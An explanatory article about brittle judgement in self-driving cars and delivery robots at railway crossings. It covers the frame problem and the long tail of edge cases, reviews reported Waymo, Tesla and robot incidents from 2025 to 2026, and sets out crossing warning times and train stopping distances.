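# Brittle judgement in autonomous vehicles and robots: trains, tracks and other hazards a machine fails to anticipate

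## What does it mean for a machine's judgement to be brittle?

A self-driving car uses software for some or all of its steering, braking and accelerating, based on data from cameras and other sensors. The best of these systems drive well on ordinary streets. Their behaviour in rare situations is harder to assess, and a railway track is a good place to study it because the danger there is easy to state.

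A car in slow traffic stops behind another vehicle at a grade crossing, where a road crosses a railway at the same level. Its wheels are between the rails. No train is in sight, the signals are dark and the gates are up. Software that searches the camera images for something the car might hit will find nothing. A competent driver would still want to get off the tracks, and would probably not have stopped there in the first place.

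A machine detects a hazard by picking out something that already leaves a trace in its sensor data, such as a pedestrian or a lowered gate. To anticipate a hazard, it has to infer from the kind of place and how people use it that something not yet in the data may arrive. *A Survey of Reasoning in Autonomous Driving Systems* (2026) gives two examples from ordinary roads: a careful driver slows down for an obstruction that creates a blind spot, and for a vehicle coming the wrong way, which is a sign of trouble further on. The track case is different because the car created the danger by deciding to stop there, when the same stop three car lengths back would have been harmless.

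### The vocabulary

A machine's judgement is brittle if it works well in familiar conditions but fails abruptly in unfamiliar ones. For example, a self-driving car might drive over a thousand railway crossings without trouble, then stop on the tracks and stay there the first time traffic blocks the far side.

An edge case is a rare situation that a system's designers did not plan for and its training did not cover. IBTimes UK's *Local Films Daring Escape as Waymo Self-Driving Car Hits Train Tracks* (2026) reports that Andrew Maynard, a professor at Arizona State University, used the term about a driverless Waymo car that got onto light rail tracks in Phoenix in January 2026, and added that it "drove like a machine rather than a person". This is his interpretation, not an established cause.

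Edge cases, known together as the long tail, are each rare, but there are so many kinds that together they are common enough to matter. At a railway crossing, a gate may stick halfway, a second train may follow close behind the first, or a railway worker may wave cars through against a red signal. Any one car may never meet any of these, but a fleet that drives millions of miles will keep meeting edge cases of some kind. According to *A Survey of Reasoning in Autonomous Driving Systems*, the performance of current models drops sharply in such situations, and nobody can list them all beforehand.

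A situation is out-of-distribution for a system when its objects or their arrangement are unlike those in the system's training data. *A Machine Learning Perspective on Automated Driving Corner Cases* (2025) formalises this idea. The system never receives a real scene $x_T$, only the recording $x_O = S(x_T)$ made by its sensor $S$, and it learns from a finite set of labelled recordings. The paper distinguishes two kinds of corner case, its term for an edge case. In a semantic corner case, a new kind of object appears in an otherwise normal image, such as a maintenance truck driving along the rails on railway wheels. In a co-variate corner case, the whole image changes although everything in it is familiar, as with a well-known crossing in a blizzard.

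The car in the queue fits neither definition very well, because rails, cars and asphalt are all familiar and the picture is sharp. The problem is their positions relative to one another. The train does not appear in $x_O$, so analysing the recording more closely will not reveal it. Any warning has to come from the rails, the signs or a map.

The operational design domain is the set of roads, weather, speeds and other conditions in which a system's designers intend it to drive itself. The 2018 wording of the standard definition, which ASAM's *OpenODD Concept Paper* quotes, also mentions the time of day and the presence or absence of particular road features. A company could therefore include streets with gated crossings and exclude streets where trams share the lane. People easily confuse this domain with the range of situations covered by the training data, but a gated crossing at noon may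 be inside the domain even if a jammed gate there resembles nothing in the data.

*Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), a standard from the engineering body SAE International, defines six levels of automation, from 0 to 5. It classifies systems by the roles their design assigns to the human and the software, regardless of how well either performs them. At Level 2, which most people know as driver assistance, the software steers and brakes while a human driver must supervise throughout. If a Level 2 car stops on railway tracks, the driver is responsible for noticing and driving off, even if they were looking at a phone when it stopped.

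Within its operational design domain, a Level 4, or driverless, system drives without a human driver. According to a presentation by SAE International, the driver has no role in the driving task at this level, so anyone in a car on the rails is a passenger. If the system cannot continue the trip, it should reach a minimal risk condition, meaning a stable and usually stopped state, but a car stopped on a railway could be hit by a train. The vehicle may also receive remote assistance, in which a distant human gives advice or permission while the vehicle still does its own driving.

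### The parts of a driving system

Engineers have traditionally built driving systems as a chain of parts, each passing its results to the next. *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (2026) and *A Survey on Deep Multi-Task Learning in Connected Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) describe much the same chain. Every part helps keep a car off the tracks.

- Sensors collect the raw data. They include cameras, radar, lidar (which measures distance with laser light), satellite positioning, and instruments that track the motion of the wheels and body. At a crossing they would have to register rails that lie flush with the road surface, as well as the signs and lamps.
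- Mapping and localisation combine these data with a stored map to establish where the car is. The map would have to contain the track, including one that opened last month, and the position estimate would have to be good enough to show whether the rear bumper has cleared the rails.
- Perception turns the data into labelled things, often boxes drawn around vehicles and people. Here it would have to label the rails as a railway and measure the free space beyond them.
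- Prediction forecasts how other road users will move over the next several seconds. It would have to forecast that the queue beyond the crossing will not move up in time. A train that is still a minute away lies outside this horizon, and a train that perception has not found has no path to forecast.
- Planning chooses a safe and comfortable path. It would have to hold the car back until there is room on the far side and, if the car is on the rails anyway, rank getting off them above comfort.
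- Control converts the path into commands for steering, throttle and brakes. This is probably the least of the difficulties on a track, as long as the vehicle itself works.

No single part on this list is designed to anticipate trains. Engineers can divide that task among several parts, and it would help a lot to mark a zone around the tracks on the map and add a planning rule against stopping in it. But the rule works only for tracks that are on the map, and only in circumstances its writer anticipated.

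The chain has practical advantages, since engineers can debug or replace one part at a time. Its weakness is in the connections between the parts. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) points out that perception may score well on detecting objects when that score has little to do with good planning, and that prediction may produce forecasts the planner cannot use. An end-to-end system replaces the hand-designed connections, and sometimes the separate parts, with a neural network that engineers train as a whole. The network takes in sensor data, the car's own state, the map and the intended route, and outputs either a driving plan or direct control commands. Many of these systems still have a good deal of internal structure, but the survey calls them end-to-end because training fits all the learned parts to the final driving behaviour.

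In a purely end-to-end system, nobody writes a rule against stopping on the tracks. The network has to learn not to stop there from examples of driving, most of which presumably show cars crossing without incident. Examples of a driver hurrying off the tracks must be very rare.

### Brittleness in the 1980s

Computer scientists were complaining that expert systems were brittle well before anyone sold rides in driverless cars. An expert system is a program that holds a specialist's knowledge, typically as if-then rules. In *Some Expert Systems Need Common Sense*, John McCarthy (1984) called such programs brittle, meaning that they are difficult to extend beyond the scope their designers had contemplated and usually do not recognise their own limitations.

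McCarthy's example was MYCIN, a program that advised physicians on bacterial infections of the blood and on meningitis. Within this field, it scored better than medical students, interns and practising physicians, and about as well as specialists who worked under the same conditions. But its variables represented only things such as bacteria, symptoms, tests and antibiotics, not doctors, hospitals, illness or death. If a user entered cholera bacteria in the patient's intestines, MYCIN recommended two weeks of tetracycline and nothing else. McCarthy remarked that this would presumably kill the bacteria, but that the patient would most likely be dead long before then.

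A physician would know to treat the diarrhoea as well, so McCarthy thought MYCIN did reasonably well as long as its user had common sense and understood its limits. Level 2 driving also relies on a user like this, but Level 4 operates without one.

McCarthy's *Common Sense Knowledge*, a later part of the same essay, returns to the cholera case to illustrate a problem about time. To plan intelligently, a program must be able to determine the effects of its own actions and also cope with events that happen at the same time. The patient, for example, is losing fluid while the antibiotic works. McCarthy considered it a major unsolved problem to find a notation that could conveniently express what people know about concurrent events. The queue at the crossing poses the same problem, since a train may be getting closer while the car waits for a gap.

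Douglas Lenat wanted to cure brittleness by giving programs the general knowledge they lacked. Lenat, Prakash and Shepherd (1985), in *CYC*, described a project to write down, over the coming decade, a very large body of facts about the world and methods for reasoning with them. They argued that people cope with the unexpected by falling back on more and more general knowledge as their specialised knowledge gives out, and that expert systems had nothing to fall back on. They gave the example of a medical rule that if a doctor asks a patient about a symptom and the patient says yes, the program should conclude that the patient has it. The rule looks sensible to readers because they know what doctors, patients and questions are. The program handles these terms as arbitrary symbols, so it can't consider that the patient misheard, lied or misremembered unless someone enters those exceptions.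 Cyc was meant to derive them from general facts about communication and memory. The driving rule "stop behind the stopped car ahead" similarly needs an exception for when stopping would leave the vehicle on a railway.

In *Cognitive Wheels* (1984), the philosopher Daniel Dennett used a story to explain why a large stock of knowledge might still not be enough. A robot named R1 has the sole task of looking after itself, and its spare battery is in a locked room with a time bomb. R1 finds the room and the key. The battery is on a wagon, so R1 plans to pull the wagon out, and does so before the bomb goes off. But the bomb is on the wagon too. R1 had that fact in its memory but had not inferred that pulling the wagon out would bring the bomb along.

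The designers build a second robot, R1D1, which deduces the side-effects of its plans before it acts. Faced with the same wagon, it proves that pulling the wagon out will not change the colour of the walls. The bomb explodes while it is trying to prove that the wheels will make more turns than there are wheels. The designers then add a method for tagging each implication as relevant or irrelevant, and call the new robot R2D1. It sits outside the room and does nothing. When they shout at it to do something, it answers that it is busy ignoring thousands of implications it has found irrelevant and putting each of them on a list, and the bomb goes off again.

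R1 resembles the car that closes up on the vehicle in front and ends up on the rails. The two later robots resemble a car that is still working through its options when the train arrives. Better information would not have saved them. Dennett imagines R1D1 with perfect probabilities for every effect of its action, such as 0.7864 that the wheels will make an audible noise and 0.997 that the bomb will stay on the wagon. The robot would still have to find the one that matters, among a great many, in time. "A walking encyclopedia will walk over a cliff, for all its knowledge of cliffs", he wrote, unless it is designed to bring up the right facts at the right moment.

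Dennett called this the frame problem, a term McCarthy and Patrick Hayes had coined for a narrower puzzle in logic. To deduce the result of an action, a program needs statements of what the action leaves alone as well as what it changes. For example, it needs one statement that a blue block stays blue when someone moves it, another that the block stays blue when someone gives it away, and so on for every property and every kind of action. R1's mistake was to take the obvious shortcut of assuming that an action changes only what its definition mentions.

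Dennett's essay discusses a proposal by Marvin Minsky and Roger Schank to give programs a stock of stereotyped situations, whose normal features the program would take for granted. Dennett agreed that such programs perform reasonably well while the world matches their stereotypes. When it doesn't, he wrote, they typically cannot recover gracefully, and a designer has to patch them case by case. This criticism is closely relevant to modern driving software, although a trained network learns its patterns from data and is patched by retraining. Much of the present dispute is about whether that makes it different in kind from the programs Dennett described.

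### Does driving need common sense?

Gary Marcus argues in *Face It, Self-Driving Cars Still Haven't Earned Their Stripes* (2023) that machine learning works to the degree that the situations a system meets resemble the ones it trained on. A person who has seldom seen a parade can still reason that there are a lot of people in the road and it would be best to wait. A system that has only memorised examples may fail to fit the crowd into its category for individual pedestrians. IEEE Spectrum's *What Self-Driving Cars Tell Us About AI Risks* (2023), an essay by a former senior safety adviser at the American road safety regulator, adds that such software cannot take account of "unobserved factors" that a person would consider. A train that has not yet arrived is a clear example of such a factor.

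The essay's example is a crash in June 2022. A driverless Cruise car began a feasible left turn, then braked and stopped in the middle of the intersection because its software predicted that an oncoming car would turn. The oncoming car went straight and hit it. Cautious software stops when its predictions are uncertain, but in this case stopping was the worst option.

Some researchers conclude that more data will not solve the problem. *A Survey of Reasoning in Autonomous Driving Systems* argues that nobody can collect enough examples of events that are rare by definition, so the system must be able to reach a sound decision by reasoning, without precedent. Others want to combine learning from data with reasoning. Lenat and Marcus (2023), in *Getting from Generative AI to Trustworthy AI*, proposed pairing language models with explicit knowledge of the kind that Cyc holds. *Correcting Autonomous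 Driving Object Detection Misclassifications with Automated Commonsense Reasoning* (2026) makes a similar proposal for cars, with learned perception and a separate layer of commonsense reasoning.

The reply is that driving may not need general common sense, only enough learned regularities. *A Machine Learning Perspective on Automated Driving Corner Cases* holds that developers can resolve corner cases by adding well-chosen samples to the training data, or by altering existing images to imitate the conditions they expect. Older texts offer some support. MYCIN made no prognosis, and McCarthy allowed that it could do without one in so narrow a field, because the doctors who supplied its rules had already considered what the treatments would do. A network that learns from human drivers might likewise acquire their foresight second-hand. Dennett left open whether a well-integrated set of routines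 could suffice for the more mindless tasks. He also suspected that people stay out of trouble less by planning ahead than by remembering lore and checking their progress often. For railway crossings, the lore amounts to one rule, that a driver should not enter until the vehicle can get clear.

Marcus complained in 2016 that driverless cars struggled with snow and rain. By 2023 he conceded that weather had become less of a problem, though he thought that edge cases had "by no means gone away". By January 2026 Waymo had more than 2,500 cars, according to NDTV's *Waymo Self-Driving Car With Passenger Inside Gets Stuck On Rail Track*. A fleet of that size shows that cars can handle much of ordinary traffic by relying on learned regularities, which the critics mostly did not deny. It is much weaker evidence that they can handle rare situations.

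The disagreement is about how varied the rare incidents are. If most incidents on tracks are variations on a few patterns, more examples, better maps and a rule or two should eliminate them one by one, and a driverless car won't need a theory of trains, just as MYCIN didn't need a theory of death. But if each new incident violates a different assumption, developers will only be able to patch each problem after it has caused an incident.

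## What has happened when self-driving cars and robots met trains?

Most public information about these incidents comes from bystanders' videos, transit agencies' press offices and company spokespeople. The videos show where a vehicle stood and how it moved, but not what its software had detected or whether someone in a remote office was already dealing with the problem. Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, presumably has logs showing both for its own cars, but it gave reporters a partial explanation of only one of the three main Waymo incidents below.

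### Phoenix, 7 January 2026

At about 9 a.m. on a Wednesday, an employee of Valley Metro, which runs Phoenix's light rail, saw a driverless Waymo car on the northbound tracks near the corner of Southern and Central Avenues. A local business owner posted a video of it, and InsideEVs' *Phoenix Customer Gets In Waymo. Then It Stops On Tracks* describes the video step by step.

In the video, the car is standing on the tracks with a passenger inside while a light rail train comes up behind. Someone says "get out", and the passenger does. The video then cuts to the car driving a few feet along the track with its hazard lights on before it slows and stops. The camera pans to a train on the same track, one stop away, and the car reverses slowly towards it. InsideEVs remarks that the car could have driven over the kerb and back onto the road instead.

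The reversing looks absurd, though the car may have been trying to return to where it had entered the tracks. That is a guess, which the video neither confirms nor rules out. The reports differ slightly on when the passenger got out. SlashGear's *Waymo Car Caught On Video Cruising Down Light Rail Tracks* says the passenger jumped out once the car started moving. CTV News' *Self-driving car stops on light rail tracks as train approaches* says the passenger fled a stopped car, which fits the description of the video better.

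How the car left the tracks is unclear. Valley Metro's control centre sent staff to the scene, and the agency said Waymo had been told. The car had gone before the police arrived, and the scene was clear by 9:15. While the car blocked the tracks, northbound and southbound trains swapped passengers and then turned back the way they had come, according to the agency's statement in SlashGear. Valley Metro reported no significant delays.

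Someone at Waymo may have helped. Andrew Maynard, the professor who called this an edge case, told a local station that the company has a team for such situations. WSOC-TV's *Waymo car drives on train tracks; passenger runs from vehicle* reports him as saying that the team either drives the car off the tracks manually or sends it instructions for driving itself off. Maynard is an outsider describing what the team can do in general, so his account doesn't establish that anyone did this in Phoenix.

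In an earlier case, a Waymo support agent described having less control over the car. *Self-driving Waymo stops in the middle of traffic in viral video* describes a clip in which a Waymo car has stopped on tracks with a trolley waiting behind it. A passenger tells the agent, "We are currently blocking a train." The agent promises to escalate the problem and explains that the team can "provide suggestions to the car", which continues to drive itself. Meanwhile, the trolley's operator climbs out and tries to wave the car away.

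SlashGear reports that when CBS News asked Waymo for a statement about the Phoenix incident, the company said that safety was its top priority and gave no further information.

There had been construction in the area, and the light rail there was less than a year old. Maynard suggested that this could have contributed to the incident, according to The Truth About Cars' *Waymo Goes Off The Rails Figuratively By Going On The Rails Literally*. SlashGear went further and wrote that Waymo's systems "apparently" held older map data. Waymo had confirmed neither explanation.

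The theory is correct that the railway was new. City of Phoenix's *South Central-Downtown Hub Light Rail Extension Opens June 7* (2025) gives the opening date of the line into south Phoenix, seven months before the incident. But seven months is a long time for a company that depends on detailed maps. WSOC-TV also cites a local report that Waymo updates its routes and systems weekly. If that is true, it would be surprising for a whole railway to be missing from the map. A temporary lane layout around roadworks could more easily have confused the car, since a road crew can change one overnight. The car may also have misread the street despite having a correct map. The theory is plausible, but nobody outside Waymo can currently tell which of these explanations is correct.

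### Miami, 15 January 2026

A week later, at around 8 p.m. on a Thursday, Guillermo Dapelo was walking his dogs in Miami when he saw a food delivery robot standing on the railway tracks. He filmed the robot staying still until a train run by Brightline, a Florida passenger railway, crushed it. FOX 7 Austin's *Caught on camera* (2026) includes his account.

Dapelo said the robot had been stuck for about 15 minutes. He said that someone making an Uber Eats delivery had called "the company" to report the robot's location, and that the train arrived within minutes of the call. He didn't say whether the call went to Uber or to the robot's operator. He is the only source for the 15 minutes and the phone call.

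OECD's *Autonomous Delivery Robot Destroyed by Train After Malfunction in Miami* names the operator as Coco, attributes the stop to a hardware failure, and says that human "safety pilots" monitor the robots. It is an incident database entry whose text is labeled as AI-generated, and it doesn't identify the part that failed. This makes it weak evidence that a hardware failure caused the stop, although nothing in Dapelo's account contradicts that explanation.

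If the hardware did fail, the robot's judgement was not at fault, because a robot with a dead motor cannot get out of a train's way even if it recognises the danger. But people were supposed to be monitoring the robot, and one bystander says that somebody had phoned in its location. Nobody carried it off the tracks during the 15 minutes, and the train did not stop in time. Leaving it there may therefore have been a failure of judgement by the whole system, including the remote supervisors and their arrangements, if any, for contacting the railway.

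There may have been a second collision. In *Delivery robot hit by Brightline train after getting stuck on tracks*, Knese (2026) reported for the Miami station WPLG that a Brightline train had destroyed a food delivery robot in Fort Lauderdale on a Friday, while bystanders could do nothing. The collision briefly stopped traffic on the line. The city and day differ from those in Dapelo's report, but the events are otherwise almost identical.

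WPLG may have got the place and day of the Miami collision wrong. Knese lists earlier trouble with delivery robots in the region, such as robots stuck on kerbs or blocking sidewalks, but doesn't mention that a train had already hit one. That would be an odd omission if the Miami collision had happened the evening before. On the other hand, WPLG doesn't say which Friday it means or who operated the robot, and it quotes two residents by name. It's unclear from its report whether Brightline trains destroyed one robot or two that winter.

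### Austin, 7 March 2026

The Waymo car in Austin, Texas, stopped between the crossing's gate and the track, and the gate arm came down on its roof. A train then passed in front of it. Waymo said nobody was on board, according to ABC News' *Waymo vehicle stops inside railway crossing gate* (2026). Ground News' *Waymo Restricts some Routes After Viral Video* (2026), an automated summary of other outlets' reports, places the crossing on East Koenig Lane.

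According to The Independent's *Terrifying moment Waymo stops between railway tracks and stop arm* (2026), Waymo's analysis of this case showed that the car approached at 22 mph (35 km/h) and started to slow about 13 metres from the gate, after the crossing's lights had begun to flash. It stopped more than 2.5 metres before the tracks, which its software had determined to be a safe distance. A company spokesperson described the car as "acting conservatively".

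Waymo also said its car passed the gate because stopping before the arm would have required braking so hard that a vehicle behind might have hit it. BGR's *Waymo Driverless Taxi Narrowly Avoids Disaster At Railroad Crossing* (2026) reports this explanation, citing the Austin television station KXAN.

This account is coherent, and it describes a different kind of failure from the one in Phoenix. The software detected the signal, factored in the risk of a rear-end collision, and chose to stop between the gate and the rails. Whether a better option remained at that speed and distance depends on reaction time and braking. As with the Cruise vehicle that braked in the middle of an intersection in 2022, a cautious rule stopped the car somewhere a careful driver would not want to be.

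Land Line's *Waymo driverless vehicle has close call with train* cites guidance on a Texas state website that drivers should stop at least 15 feet (about 4.6 metres) and no more than 50 feet from the nearest rail. Waymo's figure of 2.5 metres is a little over half that minimum. Waymo did say "more than" 2.5 metres, but if the car had met the state's minimum, the company would probably have said so.

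The Independent's headline describes the train as "inches away" from the car, which is hard to reconcile with Waymo's measurement. Part of the discrepancy arises because a train is wider than the space between its rails, so its side passes closer to a waiting car than the rail does. The camera angle may explain the rest. The train did not touch the car in any of these accounts.

Waymo acknowledged a second stop of the same kind. That car had been travelling at about 20 mph and stopped 2.5 metres from the track, again past the gate. According to Ground News, the company did not say when or where this happened. A single bad stop could be a fluke of timing, but two suggest that the software was responding the same way whenever the lights came on at an awkward moment.

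Waymo's response fits that reading. "We recognize the concern caused by stopping past the crossing gate," its spokesperson said. MotorBiscuit's *Waymo Pauses Railroad Crossings After Heart-Stopping Texas Train Near-Miss* reports that the company temporarily restricted its cars at similar crossings while it reviewed the event and refined the system's response. Jenkins's *Video Shows Waymo Driverless Car Stop Near Train Tracks in Austin*, citing KXAN, reports that Waymo also promised stricter parameters. So Waymo changed the behaviour while maintaining that it had been safe. CapMetro, the transit agency that runs the train, said only that it was reviewing the data.

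To put the event in proportion, the company said its vehicles had crossed railways safely "millions of times", and BGR reports that it also cited over 300 similar crossings without a problem. The first figure is weak evidence about this failure, because the warning lights were presumably off at nearly all of those crossings. The second could be much more relevant, depending on what "similar" meant, which BGR doesn't explain. If it meant approaches on which the lights began to flash late, two bad stops against some 300 good ones is a failure rate of about one in 150, which would be poor for any driver.

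### San Diego, November 2026

The car in San Diego got onto the tracks and then got itself off them. SicurAUTO.it's *Waymo impazzisce al passaggio a livello* describes the video, which was filmed in the evening on a wet road. A white Waymo minivan stands between two lowered gates at a crossing beside a downtown trolley station, with the red lights flashing. After some hesitation, it reverses hard through the gate behind it, breaking the arm. It then moves sideways and forwards, away from the tracks, and a train passes in the background.

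The sources disagree about the date of the San Diego incident. Asianet Newsable's *Driverless Robotaxi Smashes Through Railroad Barrier* gives Tuesday 17 November. The Machine Record's *A driverless Waymo robotaxi stopped on San Diego trolley tracks*, an entry in a public register of robot incidents, takes that date from Asianet Newsable and notes that people were sharing the footage that day. But KPBS's *Push for local control of driverless vehicles continues* reports that the Metropolitan Transit System (MTS), which runs the trolley, said on Wednesday that the car had backed through the gates on Monday 16 November. SicurAUTO.it also gives the 16th. MTS is the better source because the car broke its gate, and the 17th is probably the day the video spread.

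Reports differ on whether the car had passengers. SicurAUTO.it says that nobody was aboard. Mondo, a Bosnian news site, cites a report by the local broadcaster CBS8 in which a station security guard said that two passengers had been in the car and got out as soon as they saw the gates coming down. The empty car reversed immediately afterwards. If the guard is right, both accounts can be true of different moments, and someone who watched only the video would see an empty car.

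Mondo adds that the car's rear window broke and nobody was hurt. A Waymo employee came after the police had finished and drove the car away.

Nobody has established why the car stopped there. Asianet Newsable cites local reports that it had "apparently" made a wrong turn near the station, and also describes heavy traffic at the intersection. SicurAUTO.it states as fact that the software entered the crossing without being certain that it could clear it in time. A wrong turn onto the tracks would make the San Diego case similar to the one in Phoenix, whereas entering a crossing without enough room on the far side is the mistake made by the car in the queue. The video starts too late to show which happened, and SicurAUTO.it gives no evidence for its version.

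MTS said it was investigating, was in contact with Waymo and the California Public Utilities Commission, and would report the incident to the state's Department of Motor Vehicles. Waymo did not answer KPBS's questions about the event, but said that its service "continues to operate safely on surface streets" and provides more than half a million trips a week. Waymo probably specified surface streets because the state had banned it from California's freeways the week before.

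The escape itself looks like good judgement. Software that treated a lowered gate as a fixed obstacle would have stayed on the tracks. People in the video can be heard approving of the manoeuvre, and some commenters online compared it favourably with human drivers who stay put in the same position. The escape also counts against Maynard's claim after Phoenix that people are good at working their way around a brand new situation and "Waymos don't have that capability."

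How much the manoeuvre counts depends on who made the decision. The car may have planned it alone, either because its designers had foreseen the situation or because its software could handle one they hadn't. Or a remote worker may have told it to back out, which would also fit the hesitation before it reversed. Asianet Newsable writes that an "automated sensor kicked in", but that doesn't explain the decision, because a sensor only supplies data.

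### Tesla's driver assistance

The Tesla cases are harder to interpret because the cars have drivers. Autopilot and, despite its name, Full Self-Driving (FSD) are Level 2 systems, which a driver must supervise at all times.

In June 2025, at about 5:30 on a Saturday morning, a Tesla turned left onto a railway in Sinking Spring, Pennsylvania, and went 40 to 50 feet along it. Jalopnik's *Tesla In 'Self-Drive Mode' Hit By Train After Turning Onto Train Tracks* recounts what the local fire commissioner, Jared Renshaw, told reporters. Everyone got out with their belongings. A few minutes later, a train passed on the adjacent tracks and took off the car's mirror, causing little other damage. A crew used a crane to lift the car clear because the authorities worried that loading it onto a flatbed truck could damage the battery and start a fire.

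Renshaw said the car was "in self-drive mode when it happened". As Jalopnik points out, only the driver's word supports this. A driver who has just put a car on a railway has a reason to blame the software, and may also be mistaken about what was switched on. The phrase could mean either Autopilot or FSD. Basic Autopilot follows a lane and doesn't make turns at junctions, so a left turn suggests FSD, if software was steering at all.

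The same uncertainty affects many reports about Teslas on tracks. The car's data could show which mode was engaged, but news stories usually appear within a day or two and rely on what the driver told the police or posted online. Such accounts are better evidence that something went wrong on a railway than that the software was driving.

Jalopnik mentions two earlier cases in California. In 2024 a Tesla drove onto tracks in Woodland, and the police department reminded the public that Autopilot does not replace attentive driving. Early in 2025 another Tesla turned left onto tracks in Santa Monica. Its driver drove along the rails until he found a way off, and reportedly ran a red light to escape an oncoming train. He did intervene, as Level 2 automation requires, but late.

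The article also accuses Tesla of knowing about the problem and doing nothing. It cites as proof that such incidents have kept happening, but they would also have kept happening if Tesla had tried a fix that didn't work.

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the American road safety regulator, has included railways in a wider investigation of FSD. NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2025) opened the case, PE25012, on 7 October 2025. It covers every Tesla equipped with FSD, an estimated 2,882,566 vehicles. The agency started from 58 reported incidents, of which 44 were complaints made directly to it and 14 came from mandatory crash reports and the media. The 58 incidents included 14 crashes and 23 injuries, but no deaths.

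Nearly all of the detail in the document concerns ordinary roads. The two main types of incident are a car with FSD engaged failing to stop or stay stopped at a red light, and a car with FSD engaged moving into a lane of oncoming traffic. Railways come up once, where NHTSA wrote that the investigation would extend to other situations in which such behaviour might arise, "such as when approaching railroad crossings". NHTSA did not say how many of the 58 incidents, if any, took place at a crossing.

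The document records how an inquiry began and contains no finding of a defect. A preliminary evaluation is the first formal stage of an NHTSA investigation, and the agency can close it or upgrade it to a deeper engineering analysis.

Tesla says the driver is responsible at all times. NHTSA's central question was whether FSD sometimes acts so unexpectedly that the driver has no real opportunity to supervise it. The agency set out to examine what warning drivers received and how much time they had to respond. Some complainants said that FSD gave no warning of what it was about to do. The question is relevant to the railway cases because a left turn onto a railway takes only a couple of seconds. A driver who expected the car to continue to the next street might not react until the wheels were on the ballast, where getting the car out again is much harder than braking would have been.

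### What kinds of failure were these?

The table sorts the incidents by what went wrong first, which is the thing a remedy would have to change.

| Kind of failure | Cases | How well established |
|---|---|---|
| Track taken for a lane | Phoenix; Sinking Spring and Santa Monica, probably Woodland | Video shows the Phoenix car driving along the track, for an unconfirmed reason. For the Teslas, it is uncertain whether software was driving. |
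| Crossing entered without room to leave | Possibly San Diego | SicurAUTO.it asserts it. Asianet Newsable's unconfirmed wrong turn would move the case up a row. |
| Signal or gate ignored | No clear case here | The San Diego car broke a gate, but in order to leave the tracks. The red-light complaints to NHTSA concern road intersections. |
| Stop made too late | Austin, and the second stop that Waymo acknowledged | Waymo supplied the speeds and distances, and maintains that the cars were a safe distance from the rails. |
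| Machine immobilised by a fault | Miami | OECD's summary gives a hardware failure. The cause in Fort Lauderdale, if that was a separate event, is unknown. |

The earlier case of a Waymo blocking a trolley doesn't clearly fit any row. Where trams and cars share a lane, a car may be allowed on the rails, and the mistake is staying there.

The first row has the most cases, and they come from two companies that developed their software separately, so a bug peculiar to one of them is a less likely cause. Rails set into asphalt are parallel, roughly as far apart as a car's wheels, and often lead off from an ordinary junction. Asianet Newsable says the boundary between traffic lane and rail corridor is hard to make out in downtown San Diego. Human drivers turn onto railways too, especially in the dark, and the Sinking Spring incident happened at 5:30 in the morning.

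This partly answers whether rare incidents are variations on a few patterns or each violate a different assumption. Taking a track for a lane looks like a pattern, and so does stopping late at a gate, given that Waymo found two examples. Developers can work on both, but the patterns have little to do with one another. A perfect map of every railway in Phoenix would not have changed where the Austin car stopped, and neither better maps nor earlier stopping at gates would have moved the robot in Miami.

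The sample is also small and biased, since these cases became public mostly because somebody was filming, which is more likely in a city centre. There is no incident to post about when a Tesla driver grabs the wheel in time, and a driverless car that stops on the rails at an empty crossing at night may appear only in its operator's logs. The cases therefore show which failures are possible, but not how often they happen or whether Waymo's cars are worse at crossings than Tesla's.

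In three cases, in Phoenix, San Diego and Sinking Spring, people were in a vehicle that stood on the tracks with a train on the way. All of them reportedly got out on their own initiative. What the vehicle did after that mattered less for their safety, but it still mattered for everyone on the train. Passengers can't be counted on to get out, since one who is asleep, very young or unable to walk would depend entirely on the vehicle.

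The fixes companies have disclosed so far are narrow. Several of the red-light incidents in NHTSA's investigation happened at one intersection in Joppa, Maryland, and the agency understood that Tesla had since acted to address the issue there. Waymo's restriction after Austin was broader, covering all "similar" crossings. But the company had to decide which crossings were similar to the one where its car had stopped, and in November another of its cars got stuck at a crossing in a different city.

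## How much time is there on the tracks, and what must the machine work out?

At a US grade crossing with working signals, the lights must start to flash at least 20 seconds before a through train arrives in normal operation, according to eCFR's *Grade Crossing Safety*, the federal rules on crossing equipment. The lights must flash for at least three seconds before the gate arm starts to fall, and the arm must be horizontal at least five seconds before the train arrives. TxDOT's *Minimum Time*, guidance from the Texas transport department, breaks down the 20 seconds in the same way. A car whose software reacts only to a fully lowered gate could therefore have five seconds left.

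Many crossings give more warning than this. *Engineered Treatments*, part of a Federal Highway Administration handbook, suggests an extra second for every 10 feet of crossing beyond the first 35, so a 65-foot crossing would get 23 seconds. The handbook also describes circuits that time the warning using the train's speed as it enters the circuit, so a train that speeds up afterwards arrives early. For example, if the lights come on 20 seconds ahead of a train doing 40 mph that then accelerates at 0.3 m/s², it arrives after about 17.5 seconds.

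Warnings can also be too long. FHWA cites research in which a significant number of drivers tried to go around the gates once the warning lasted more than 40 to 50 seconds. A machine would not get impatient, but like a driver, it can't tell from flashing lights when a train will arrive, only that one is probably coming.

### How fast is the train, and can it stop?

US speed limits for trains depend on the quality of the track. Under *Classes of track* in the Code of Federal Regulations, freight trains may run at up to 40 mph and passenger trains at up to 60 mph on Class 3 track, and at up to 60 and 80 mph on Class 4. Federal rules in the eCFR also required extra control equipment on lines where trains could run at 80 mph or more, which is presumably why 79 mph became a common limit. The Federal Railroad Administration's *Highway-Rail Grade Crossing Safety* gives 110 mph as the maximum train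 speed for ordinary crossings. From there to 125 mph, an "impenetrable barrier" must block the road, and above 125 mph the agency allows no crossings.

At 79 mph, a train covers about 35 metres every second and 706 metres in 20 seconds.

The train's crew can do little to help at that point. According to *What All Drivers Need to Know About Railroad Crossings* (2021), a leaflet from the US rail safety organisation Operation Lifesaver, an average freight train at 55 mph can take a mile or more to stop. At that speed, it is only about 490 metres away when a 20-second warning starts. If the crew brakes at that moment and the train slows at a steady rate that would stop it in exactly a mile, it will still reach the crossing at about 46 mph, only two seconds later than if nobody had braked. A phone call to the railway can prevent a collision with this train only if the crew starts braking more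 than a minute before the train is due at the crossing. Passenger trains generally stop faster, but their crews would still need to know about the car while hundreds of metres away.

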